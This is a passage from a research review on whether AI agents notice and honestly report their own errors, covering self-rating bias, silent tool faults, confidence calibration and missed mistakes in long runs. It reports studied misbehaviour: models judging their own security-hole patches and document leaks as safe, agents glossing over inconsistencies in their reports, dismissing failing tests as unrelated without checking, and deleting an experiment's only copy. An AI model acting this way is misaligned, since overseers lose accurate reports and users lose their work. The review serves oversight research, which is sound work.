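For an agent, reviewing finished work before reporting on it is a different task from changing course halfway through an answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge work more leniently when it is their own. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code patches and other actions, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

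One test used bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that decide whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baseline AUROC was 0.99. When the models rated their own patches, it was 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition.

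The models' ratings of failing patches, the ones a user would most want flagged, rose more than their ratings of working patches, so the models became worse at telling the two apart. A uniform increase in ratings can't explain the drop in AUROC, since adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. If the ratings follow the standard signal detection model, with two normal distributions of equal variance, the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 3.3 to about 2.0.

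The shifts could be larger where the action was dangerous. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments with instructions to introduce security holes, and kept the cases in which the model obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when judging it as its own. In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak was its own. The opposite shift also happened, but five to ten times less often.

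The placement of the action is only part of the cause. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were presented as Sonnet's own earlier work. In the coding tests, models were lenient mainly toward patches they had written themselves. In the baseline condition, telling a model that it or another model had written the patch moved its average rating by about half a point at most. A developer who tests a model on a fixed set of patches written by people or other models may therefore see almost no bias and then rely on the model to review its own work.

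Khullar and colleagues found the bias in all ten models, but not in every combination of model and task. They also rank the models by how their harm ratings changed when someone else's essay was presented as their own. The shifts range from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3. According to the ranking's caption, a higher value means more bias, which would mean that only three of the ten models favoured themselves. But according to the accompanying text, self-favouring shifts were more common. A lower harm rating is more favourable, so the caption may have the sign backwards, and the ranking is poor evidence of which models are most biased.

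Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent trend in the bias. Reasoning models do much better on Tsui's test, but there the model still has to finish its answer and can change course, whereas in the rating test it has already committed to the work.

### What a label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the label alone in ten newer models. The models chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 instead of writing prose, which removed writing style from the comparison. Each model then scored the selections on a seven-point scale.

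Most of the models scored their own selections higher when the selections had no labels. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The label alone made a difference of 0.43 points, and they detected no effect from the true source.

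Six judges raised the marks of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their own without lowering the other model's. GPT-5.5 left its own almost unchanged (−0.02) but lowered the other model's by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two judges that had barely distinguished between selections, lowered both. A gap between the two marks can therefore arise because a judge is too lenient on work labelled as its own or too harsh on work labelled as another model's, and measuring only the gap doesn't show which.

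The two studies found explicit labels to have effects of similar size, although they seem to disagree. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because the effect of conversational position was much larger. The studies also used different material. The quality of a set of story ingredients is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to sway the judge than it does for a patch that passes or fails its tests. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

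*Cross-Context Review* (2026) concludes that a model should review its work in a fresh session, where the work arrives as outside material. The paper hypothesizes that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but does not test that explanation.

### When a tool returns a wrong value

In the experiments described so far, the error was in the model's text. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) instead placed it in the agent's tools and compared explicit errors with silent failures in 1,920 trials. The 24 tasks came from an existing benchmark for tool use and covered areas such as file systems, share trading and travel booking. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family.

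In each faulty trial, the software running the tools was set to inject a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a parameter that seemed to have been renamed. In the fourth kind, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Every call after the fault worked normally.

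Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool's result and the agent's next words and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human coder's on 85.9% of a sample of trials.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
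| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The false-alarm rate in the bottom row suggests that the 58.8% figure overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value. Agents complained about something in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If they did so equally often when they missed a wrong value, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values, because 44% plus 26.8% of the remaining 56% is roughly 59%. This is a simple model of guessing, but the true detection rate is probably nearer to 44% than to 59%.

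The three explicit faults require different responses (retrying, finding another way, rewriting the call), yet agents noticed them at nearly the same rate, 91.2% to 91.6%. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content a tool returns. The failed `cd` in the website run would fit this explanation, since it returned no message. But agents may have had no way to detect some of the wrong values. An agent can spot a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, but not a share price that is 20% too high and appears nowhere else in the run.

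#### Asking the agent to check

Kraishan repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without its reasoning phase, adding an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what the model expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Detection of plausible wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, had improved detection with a short warning, but it asked models to judge a single tool output rather than notice a problem in the middle of a task. Kraishan tested only one instruction on one family of models, so a more specific instruction might still work.

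*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) presents ToxicBench, a benchmark in which a data agent receives a corrupted result but can still access the original data. The researchers separately record whether the agent checks the result and whether the check changes its final answer. In some tests they corrupt the check as well.

#### Noticing, acting and reporting

In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts (95% interval 5.3 to 14.3), but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds of model finished the tasks about equally well. One explanation is that reasoning helps a model find another way forward more than it helps the model examine a result.

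The method may exaggerate the difference. Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and worked around it without comment counts as having missed it. Reasoning models might comment less in the text the judge read, which would fit with their changing course more often. The gap also varies by model family. It was 16.6 points for Qwen and 4.0 points for DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek gap could be due to chance.

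Corrupted values rarely spoiled the end state of the tasks. Two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time even without faults, and 60.4% of the time after a corrupted value. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value that the agent reads but does not write changes its report, but not its actions. In some trials the agent smoothed over the inconsistency in its message to the user. Someone inspecting the files or the database after such a run would find nothing wrong, although the self-report would contain a false number.

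### What planted errors leave out

Tools also fail silently when no researcher has planted a fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits ToolUniverse, a library of tools for scientific work, finds such failures, and argues that they should be attributed to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. Planted faults therefore imitate a real problem, though they may not reflect its frequency or difficulty.

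Tsui's own data suggest that planted errors are much easier to catch than natural ones. When the error was in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of word problems with a mistake by GPT-4.1, 57.6% of harder problems with a language model's genuine mistake, and 6.4% of problems with a mistake that Qwen2.5-7B had made itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.2%, 18.1% and 9.9%. The problems also get harder from group to group, and the last group contains only problems that the model had already got wrong, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of planting alone. But the last group is the one that matters for self-reporting, because an agent's own errors come from problems that it got wrong.

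Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use. The experiment supports only a minimum for natural errors. Across the tests with two sources of natural errors, the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they left uncorrected. It is unknown whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it.

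The gap may widen as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that strong models no longer make shallow, easily fixed errors, so the errors they still make are deeper. If so, a planted arithmetic slip would resemble weak models' errors more than strong models' errors. The comparison covers only a few models, so this remains a conjecture.

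A model may also recognise that it didn't write the planted text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that trained models recognise and react to text that they generated themselves, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models directly whether someone inserted text into their earlier replies. If a model recognises that a sentence isn't its own, it may reject it more readily, and a test with planted errors will then overstate how well it catches its own. Khullar and colleagues' finding that leniency was strongest towards work the model had really produced is consistent with this. Such tests could also understate the ability, because a model that makes a mistake itself may keep some internal trace of doubt about it, which it would lack when reading a planted one.

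Researchers can insert a wrong number into a reply or hide defects in files that an agent has to review, but it is hard to see how they could plant an agent's own decision to skip a test or its gradual loss of a requirement over hundreds of steps. Kraishan's runs were limited to 15 tool calls, and half of the faults occurred by the third step, when the agent could still see everything it had done. Khullar and colleagues likewise did not test long runs or the effect of compaction, in which a summary replaces most of the agent's history. No planted error in these experiments was lost from view, so the results may not apply to an agent that writes its self-report after compaction.

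## How well agents judge their own chances of success

An agent can warn a user about a step without knowing that the step is wrong, by saying that it is less sure of that step than of the others. In the website run, for example, the agent could have said that it was only about 70% sure it had the right folder, and the user would have known where to look. Such warnings help only if the agent doubts wrong steps more often than correct ones.

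Users could use help noticing agents' failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how agents had failed them. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Researchers have since tested the same ability on long tasks.

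### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. An agent can be good at either calibration or discrimination without being good at both.

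Suppose that two agents each finish 100 jobs, of which 30 succeed and 70 fail:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each successful job | 30% | 90% |
| Confidence in each failed job | 30% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 30% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Failures the user finds by checking the 20 lowest-rated jobs | about 14 | 20 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every job the same rating, so its user has to choose at random which jobs to check. Agent B is overconfident by 53 points, yet its user can find a failure every time by checking the lowest-rated jobs first. Agent A's user can tell from the ratings that about 70 of the jobs have failed, which might be reason enough to redo the whole batch, but not which ones.

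Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer with records of past jobs could learn that Agent B succeeds when it says 90% and fails when it says 80%, and relabel its ratings to match. This would not change the order of the jobs, so the AUROC would stay the same. Relabelling could not separate Agent A's successes from its failures.

Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group an agent's confidence estimates by value, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more estimates. Agent A's ECE is 0 and Agent B's is 0.59.

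### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changes to about four files and 107 lines of code on average. For each task, a second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. The second agent could read and search the files but could not run code or change anything.

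The judge made its estimate at different points. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the original code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the code with the finished patch applied. In another version of this last test, the researchers told the judge to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
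|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

(Most of the predictions before the work and after looking for bugs are the success rate plus the published gap, so they may be a point out.)

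The judges were clearly overconfident. After the work was done, they predicted success 2 to 3.5 times as often as it occurred. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. A user who checked only the work with low estimates would have missed most of the failures.

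The evidence on discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, is less conclusive. For estimates made after the work, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include pure guessing, but also a modest ability that could help a user choose what to check. The sample of 100 tasks, with 22 to 35 successes per model, is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

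In all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, although the judge had less information then. The differences are too small to be significant, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a finished patch anchors the judge on how reasonable it looks. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of an underlying browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

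Confidence fell as the work progressed. Claude's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's went from 67% to 47%. Confidence dropped in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. This is weak evidence that the judges were noticing trouble, because confidence fell at nearly the same rate in successful and failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in its successful ones. Between the first checkpoint and the halfway point, Claude's judge became less overconfident but worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52. But Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period.

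These estimates come from a fresh instance, not the agent that did the work. The fresh instance lacks the working agent's record, including any tests that agent skipped or guesses it made, and might be less lenient because the work is not its own. In a side test on 25 tasks, GPT favoured its own patches over Gemini's, Gemini favoured GPT's, and both were overconfident about all of them. The judges also couldn't run the code, which a working agent normally can. The study is therefore good evidence about reviewing a patch by reading it, but only indirect evidence about what a working agent could put in its own report.

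### Looking for bugs

Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when most attempts fail, any prompt that lowers a model's estimates of success will improve its calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates had fallen more for failed patches than for working ones.

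The prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 12 points on failed patches and by 11 on working ones, and the AUROC did not improve. In signal detection terms, it shifted GPT's threshold without improving its sensitivity. A simple statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates produced far better calibration than the prompt did, with an ECE of 0.01.

The other models may have become better at telling failed patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these gains may be due to chance.

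A bug-hunting judge can still be useful if it finds a specific fault, which an average estimate doesn't show. One patch was meant to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary judge saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting judge gave it 25%, because it found that the function that builds the catalogue's reply would still leave the identifier out. The patch failed, and a user who read this judge's reasoning would have known where to look. The extra scrutiny raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

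Asking several models for predictions would not have replaced the search for bugs. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### When the working agent gives the estimate

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own chances of success as they worked. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (a related but easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro), with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agents gave an estimate after every tool call and a final one after submitting their answer.

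All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in the judging experiment. The models, tasks and prompts all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear whether doing the work makes an agent more confident than watching it. The Sonnet models' discrimination, or ability to tell the tasks they would solve from those they would not, improved early on because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the rest. Several Sonnet models recovered much of their discrimination when asked to reflect on the submitted answer. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after the work than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

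In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether stated confidence affects what a model does. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. Models quite consistently accepted a contract when their stated confidence was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something that guides a model's choices, even though it is too high. The models received the result of each contract they accepted, and some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to accept fewer. On average, though, every model still predicted success more than half the time, while the researchers had chosen the contracts so that each model would succeed on half.

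Overconfidence about an idea can also affect a whole research project. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code and data behind five recent machine-learning papers, but not the papers' own methods, and asked them to invent methods that beat the existing baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. The researchers list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring failures, along with impatience and poor use of time. This describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't show how far its expectations exceeded its results.

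#### Better results at the end of a run

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The study tested five open-weight models, up to Kimi K2.6, on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with at most 0.60 halfway through the run.

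Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement in confidence estimates to changes of direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% once it had found a candidate and checked him. The early estimates were based on search directions that the agent later abandoned, so they were of little use in judging the final answer.

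Even at the end of their runs, the agents' average confidence was 65%, while their success rate was 31%. Confidence below 80% at that point was a reliable warning, since 95% of those runs had failed. But these runs included only 46% of all failures. In the other 54%, the agent was at least 80% confident in a wrong answer. Raising the cut-off to 90% caught 76% of failures but lowered the share of correct warnings to 88%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds, for three prompting methods, that stated confidence helps to rank attempts but is too high to read as a probability.

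The type of task doesn't seem to fully explain the difference from Kaddour and colleagues' results, even though an agent searching the web can see whether a page confirms all the clues, while a patch can look complete and still fail its tests. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the models' final estimates had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. In those runs, the agent rated its own attempt after running commands and seeing their output, while Kaddour and colleagues' judges could only read. This may explain much of the gap, though the models and the difficulty of the tasks also differed.

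If some tasks are much harder than others, an agent can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard ones, without noticing its own mistakes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. A small model he had trained to predict its own outcomes could tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. Only the second ability would help an agent report what went wrong in a particular run.

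Li and colleagues repeated one related analysis on tasks of similar difficulty. Confidence again became more informative after the agent's last change of direction, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

### Confidence in single steps

An estimate for a whole run can help a user decide which jobs to check, but not which part of a finished job to check. Few studies test estimates for parts of a run, and most of those collect the estimate before an action is carried out, when its result is still unknown.

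Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, asked a separate model, the critic, how likely each proposed action was to advance the task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its confidence in words, its AUROC was 0.50 and 0.48 on two sets of web tasks, no better than guessing, 0.59 on shell commands and 0.76 on phone apps. When the critic could also see records of similar past actions and their results, its AUROC on the web tasks rose to 0.70 and 0.76. Its low web scores were probably due in part to not knowing how websites respond, which it could not have learned by examining its own doubts. The records raised the AUROC only to 0.64 on shell commands, the kind of step that went wrong in the website run.

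Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, asked agents how confident they were in their own tool calls and code. Three of the five agents, which the researchers do not name, judged one set of function calls fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). On another set, the AUROC was as low as 0.51. One agent's confidence in its solutions to 139 programming problems had an AUROC of 0.598. A second model read the same solutions, and the probability it gave to "yes, this is correct" had an AUROC of 0.825. The code therefore contained signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence did not reflect, although the second model may have known more. Asking an agent to repeat a call and checking whether the answer changed helped little with the two agents that nearly always produced the same call again.

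Accurate confidence in each step does not give an accurate estimate for the whole run. Suppose that an agent is 95% confident in each of 20 steps, and that 95% of its steps are correct. If the errors occur independently and any error ruins the work, only about 36% of runs will succeed. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of runs, 95% will succeed. The agent's confidence in its steps is equally well calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in general form in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and find that errors cluster within real runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers rating a run by its least certain step, since one failure can ruin the run. That rule works only if the agent is unsure of the step that failed, and in the website run the agent showed no doubt about step 2.

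Some of the apparent skill in step-by-step estimates also comes from the position of the step. Long runs are often failing runs, so an agent can seem perceptive if its confidence falls as the steps go by. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Hathidara found the same problem with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Before training, its confidence at each step was close to useless for predicting whether the run would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.58 in three simulated environments. Training raised them to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model in two of the three environments.

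There is little evidence on the newest models, and older comparisons can't be safely extrapolated to them. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the most recent closed model named in these studies, as a critic of proposed actions, not as a judge of its own finished work. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which single-step programming tasks they could solve, although successive Claude models did improve.

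## How often agents catch their own mistakes in complete runs

To measure how often agents notice their own mistakes over a long task, researchers go through records of complete runs, mark the mistakes, and look for signs that the agent noticed them. Planted errors can't show this because the agent didn't make them. The detection rate depends on what the researchers count as a mistake and as noticing one.

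### The first mistake in a run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks, which they class as computer use), 565 from SWE-bench, and 102 from BixBench (data analyses in biology). Most of the runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any solution. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. This standard leaves out errors the agent had no means of seeing, such as relying on a plausible but false value from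 a tool.

The annotators located a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The detection figures don't cover another 588 runs, which failed because weak decisions gradually added up, with no single turning point.

Rahman and colleagues had a language model read each agent's reasoning after its first mistake and record whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong and, if so, whether it was only reacting to an error message. Agents acknowledged the mistake in 61.5% of runs, but mostly in response to feedback from the environment. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. If that is a share of all 1,122 runs, agents found about 14% of first mistakes unprompted and another 47% after an error message.

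The 61.5% could be wrong in either direction. The judge looked for an acknowledgement in words, so an agent that saw a failing test and corrected its code without comment counts as not having noticed. OpenHands, one of the harnesses, exposes no reasoning, so any of its runs in the count would also seem to show an agent that hadn't noticed. In the other direction, an agent can acknowledge that something is wrong without knowing what, and then it can't name the mistake in its report. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on noticing directional because the samples are smaller than for their other results.

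### Software work and computer use

Software agents never acknowledged 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A failing test or crash report shows a software agent that its code is wrong, and a passing test shows that a correction worked. The agent can keep editing until the tests pass without stating that its first edit was a mistake. Setting up a server in a terminal often involves no such test, so an agent may see that something is wrong but have no way to check whether a repair worked.

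The overall miss rate of 38.5% depends on the mix of tasks. Of the runs with a mistake, 829 were terminal tasks and 259 were software tasks. If software agents missed 76% of their mistakes, the computer-use agents on terminal tasks must have missed about a quarter of theirs. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 50%.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. These figures differ slightly from the overall recovery rates of 72% and 19%, presumably because the comparison covers a slightly different set of runs. When the two domains are pooled, agents that noticed recovered less often, but only because most of the noticing happened in computer use, where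 few agents recovered.

So in failed runs, too, software agents probably noticed about a quarter of their first mistakes and computer-use agents about three quarters. An honest report could then mention the mistake behind most computer-use failures but only about a quarter of software failures. Software agents failed much less often after a mistake, though, so in both domains an estimated one run in five ended in failure with the mistake unnoticed.

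Annotators labelled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, so the end of a failed run seldom gives the agent a reason to look back. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, but an agent can still end on a correct step that depends on an earlier error.

Rahman and colleagues also searched the runs, including those counted as solved, for unsafe actions. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A language-model judge identified 65 unsafe actions, and the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of them. Annotators had labeled 54% of these actions as correct steps because they judged only progress on the task. A detection rate based on such labels leaves out harm that the user would want to know about.

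### Errors in the agent's own earlier code

Many agents in those runs eventually received an error message. Researchers at Tencent built *FeatureArc* to test what agents notice without being told. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real software project through 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for uploaded files. In every task, the agent builds on its own code in one continuous session and sees each stage's specification only when it reaches that stage.

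Hidden tests check the code after every stage, but the agent never learns the results, and faulty code stays in place for the next stage. Across ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% ended with a working feature.

Three language models read the records. For each stage that followed a failed one, they decided by majority vote whether the agent had missed, noticed or repaired the earlier error. One researcher labelled 60 of these stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 56.

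Agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of these stages. The rate ranged from 90.2% to 99.0% across the ten agents, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 95.6%. Hunyuan 4 Preview had the lowest rate, but it is Tencent's own model and was also one of the three judges, so its small lead deserves little weight.

Agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that noticing didn't help. Perhaps this is partly because an agent that finds a specific fault in its old code knows what to fix, while an agent that acknowledges going wrong in a terminal may have seen only a symptom.

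The agents' behaviour also suggests that they were unaware of their mistakes, not just failing to report them. An agent that suspected an error in an earlier stage would presumably test more, but Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on tests after a failed stage and 15.3% after a successful one. For the nine agents that ran in the Claude Code harness, the median number of tool calls was only 4% to 18% higher after a failure.

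Lost context doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Among stages of similar length, pass rates with and without compaction differed by only 5 or 6 points. By comparison, agents passed 22.6% of stages that came right after a failure and 70.2% of those that came after a success. These are pass rates, though, so they give little direct evidence about whether agents notice their errors.

### Passing and failing self-tests

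The agents could write and run their own tests, and the last one passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages. The agent's last test passed in about 77% of the stages where its code was right and about 70% of those where it was wrong. A passing self-test was even less reliable after a failed stage. Of the 713 stages that followed a failed stage and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

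The researchers found out why by examining 60 of the stages where the agent had started from sound code and written tests for every requirement, and where those tests passed but the hidden ones failed. The specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong in 34 of these stages. The behaviour followed from the specification in another 12, and from the code the agent had started with in the remaining 14. The agent had the information it needed every time, but it had misunderstood or overlooked a requirement, and its tests had the same gap as its code.

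In 321 of the 367 stages (87.5%) where the last self-test failed, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests.

Self-reporting is more likely to help with the 298 unchecked explanations than with the undetected errors, because the agents that gave those explanations had already seen the failing test. Without learning anything more, an agent could have written "one test fails; I think it failed before my changes, but I have not checked". A user could act on that sentence even if the agent's explanation was wrong.

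### Why 38.5% and 94.9% can both be right

| | Rahman and colleagues | *FeatureArc* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A run with a first mistake (1,122) | A stage after a failed stage (about 980) |
| What counts as a mistake | A step that two people judged wrong on the evidence the agent had | Code that fails hidden tests |
| Feedback | Error messages and test output during the run | Only what the agent's own commands produce |
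| Sign of noticing | The agent acknowledges going wrong at any later point | The agent recognises the earlier failure during the new stage |
| Who judged it | Language models | Three language models by majority, with a human check |
| Never noticed | 38.5% | 94.9% |

(The 980 follows from the 50 noticed cases, which are 5.1% of the total.)

Most of the gap comes from feedback. When agents in Rahman and colleagues' runs saw no sign of trouble, they caught only about one mistake in seven, much closer to the 5% in *FeatureArc*.

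Selection explains some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues counted every first mistake, including those the agent caught a step later, whereas the stages that failed the hidden tests mostly contained errors that had survived the agent's own checks. The *FeatureArc* figure is also based on stages rather than errors, so a mistake in the first stage of a long task that the agent never notices can count again at each later stage.

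The two figures therefore imply very different limits on what an honest agent could report. Agents like those in Rahman and colleagues' runs could mention the first mistake in up to 61.5% of the runs that have one, though not always accurately. The limit is far lower for failures that remain in the finished code. In *FeatureArc*, agents noticed 50 of about 980 earlier failures and repaired 34, so even a fully honest report would have disclosed only 16 of the roughly 946 that remained, or fewer than 2%.

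The 2% figure applies to agents that were implementing the next request. The researchers did not ask them to review earlier stages or to write a final report on the whole feature. A review might find more errors, though the self-tests suggest that an agent would miss any that came from misreading the specification.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

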